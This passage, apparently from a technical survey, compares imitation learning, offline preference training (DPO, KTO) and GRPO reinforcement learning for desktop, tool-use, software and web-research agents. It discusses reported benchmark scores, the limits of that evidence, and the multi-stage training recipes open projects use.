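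Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *ARPO*, using an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. They trained the 7B model UI-TARS-1.5 with each method, using the same tasks and number of attempts. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of DPO and GRPO for a model that writes plans for a separate agent to carry out. The table also includes the tool-use experiments of Du and colleagues, which did not include preference training.

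| Task and model | Untrained | Imitation | Offline preference training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, 7B | 23.5 | 21.8 | 22.4 (DPO), 24.6 (KTO) | 26.0 |
| Writing plans | – | – | 21 (DPO) | 18 |
| Tool use, 1.7B | 17.6 | 16.4 | – | 17.2 |
| Tool use, 4B | 25.9 | 22.7 | – | 26.9 |

(Imitation on the desktop tasks means rejection-sampling fine-tuning.)

On the desktop tasks, GRPO scored highest, and DPO left the agent slightly worse than before training. The differences are small for a test of 369 tasks, where a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also took their 128 training tasks from the test, choosing ones the untrained agent had solved at least once in 16 attempts. The comparison therefore measures how well each method improves an agent on tasks it has practised. The researchers found little benefit from reinforcement learning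 on other kinds of task.

The paper's method, ARPO, adds a store of past successes to GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, ARPO replaces one with a stored success for the same task, so the model can still learn from the group. ARPO scored 27.3 in the comparison with offline methods and 29.9 in the main results, another sign that gaps of two or three points on this test mean little. In a separate experiment, GRPO raised the score of an older UI-TARS model from 15.6 to 18.3 even though the model had already been trained with DPO.

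In plan writing, by contrast, DPO did better than GRPO. It raised the success rate of the agent that followed the plans to 21%, compared with 18% for GRPO, and reduced the number of unsolved instructions from 175 to 166. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction* attributes this to reward sizes varying between instructions, since DPO uses only which of two plans is better. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because GRPO also compares attempts at the same instruction. Plan writing is also closer to writing a single reply than to acting over many turns.

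In the tool-use experiments, SFT on expert runs lowered the average score of both models. Using SFT before reinforcement learning didn't help either. With MatchTIR, the on-policy method that credits individual steps, the 1.7B model scored 21.0 without SFT and 20.3 after it, and the 4B model scored 32.7 and 32.6. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT can make a model rely too heavily on one way of solving each problem. By contrast, SFT helped far more than GRPO in the software-repair study that tested DAgger, where the untrained models rarely succeeded.

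The best method can change during training. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a software agent from the same checkpoint with SFT alone, GRPO alone or both. In the first round, SFT alone did better than GRPO alone on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. In the second round, which began with a better agent, GRPO alone came close to the combined method and SFT alone fell behind.

Two other studies help show what preference training adds to imitation, but neither includes an on-policy method. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO for agents that produce formally checkable reasoning. With a 4B model, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the SFT version. DPO improved how reliably the agent solved problems on repeated attempts more consistently than it increased the number of problems solved. With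 the 27B model, it raised by 4.6 points the share of answers that were both correct and verified. In this study, DPO mostly improved the agent's performance on problems it could already solve.

Comparisons between preference losses give less consistent results. In *TGPO* (2025), a web agent scored 34.0 with DPO and 27.1 with KTO in one setting, but 72.1 and 72.9 in another.

### Using all three methods in order

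Developers don't have to choose a single method. The MiroMind team (2025), in *MiroThinker*, trained web-research agents with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters in three stages:

1. SFT on expert runs from several strong models, after filtering or repairing runs with repeated text and invalid tool calls.
2. DPO on pairs of complete runs, one ending in a correct answer and the other in an incorrect one, with an added SFT loss on the correct run.
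3. GRPO with live tools, using each batch of attempts for exactly one update.

The team filtered failures at both of the later stages, DPO and GRPO. In the DPO pairs, even the rejected run had to reach a proper final answer, which keeps out the kind of gibberish Shi and colleagues found unhelpful. During GRPO, the team dropped failures caused by formatting errors, repetitive loops or giving up early, as well as successes with more than five network errors in a row.

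After reinforcement learning, the 30B model scored 8 to 10 points higher on average than the SFT version across BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. It also searched for longer and used its tools more. The GRPO stage normally started from the DPO model, so the gain over SFT may include DPO's contribution. The team reports no separate score for the DPO model.

The same team's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) adds a mid-training stage before the other three. This stage teaches the model single steps, such as writing a plan or summarising evidence, before it imitates complete runs. During the preference stage, a stronger model also guided the smaller model, MiroThinker-1.7-mini. The team says this worked better than standard DPO.

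They also changed GRPO, applying a stronger KL penalty to tokens that already had a low probability and came from runs scoring below the group's average. This stops training from making unlikely tokens ever less likely, which is also a risk when training on stored failures.

MiroThinker-1.7-mini performed 16.7% better than the previous 30B model on five tests and needed 43% fewer rounds of interaction. The team credits the mid-training but again gives no scores for each stage.

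Final scores are even weaker evidence about training when an agent also checks its work during the test. MiroThinker-1.7 scores 74.0 on BrowseComp, while MiroThinker-H1, which also verifies individual steps and complete answers, scores 88.2. That difference is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning in the first MiroThinker.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, replaced DPO with KTO in the middle stage of training their 9B and 27B search agents. KTO gave the better and more stable model, so they started on-policy training from that model. The data for both methods came from the same pool of runs, which included attempts from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. Good runs had to support their answers with evidence. Bad ones included wrong answers, timeouts and searches that continued after the agent had enough evidence. They point out that this compares two complete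 recipes, since KTO used single labelled runs and DPO used pairs.

### What open projects use now

Training for software agents more often goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes this sequence for models with 4 and 32 billion parameters. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* adds mid-training before these two stages and uses about 430,000 trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, most of them from the open model GLM-5.2.

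| Project | Training stages |
|---|---|
| OffSeeker | SFT, DPO |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | SFT, DPO, GRPO |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | Mid-training, SFT, DPO, GRPO |
| Bathys | SFT, KTO, on-policy reinforcement learning |
| SWE-Master | SFT, reinforcement learning |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | SFT, on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning |

Zhou and colleagues' OffSeeker is the only agent in the table whose training ends with preference optimisation; the others all finish with reinforcement learning. This suggests that teams with enough compute still expect new attempts to improve an agent after offline training, though the table is a small selection and common practice doesn't prove that a method is best.

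When a strong teacher model is available, learning from it and reinforcement learning can lead to similar final scores. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified after more than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. It also lists scores of 34.4%, 38.0% and 40.2% for three 32B agents that had learned from a stronger model. Those three agents all started from the same coding model, but the agent trained with reinforcement learning started from a different 72B model, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

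A team that already plans to finish with GRPO could test whether the preference stage improves the final agent by running GRPO from both the SFT model and the DPO model. The run from the SFT model would get enough extra attempts to match the compute used to build the preference pairs and train on them. If the two agents performed equally well, the team could drop the preference stage and use that compute for more GRPO.
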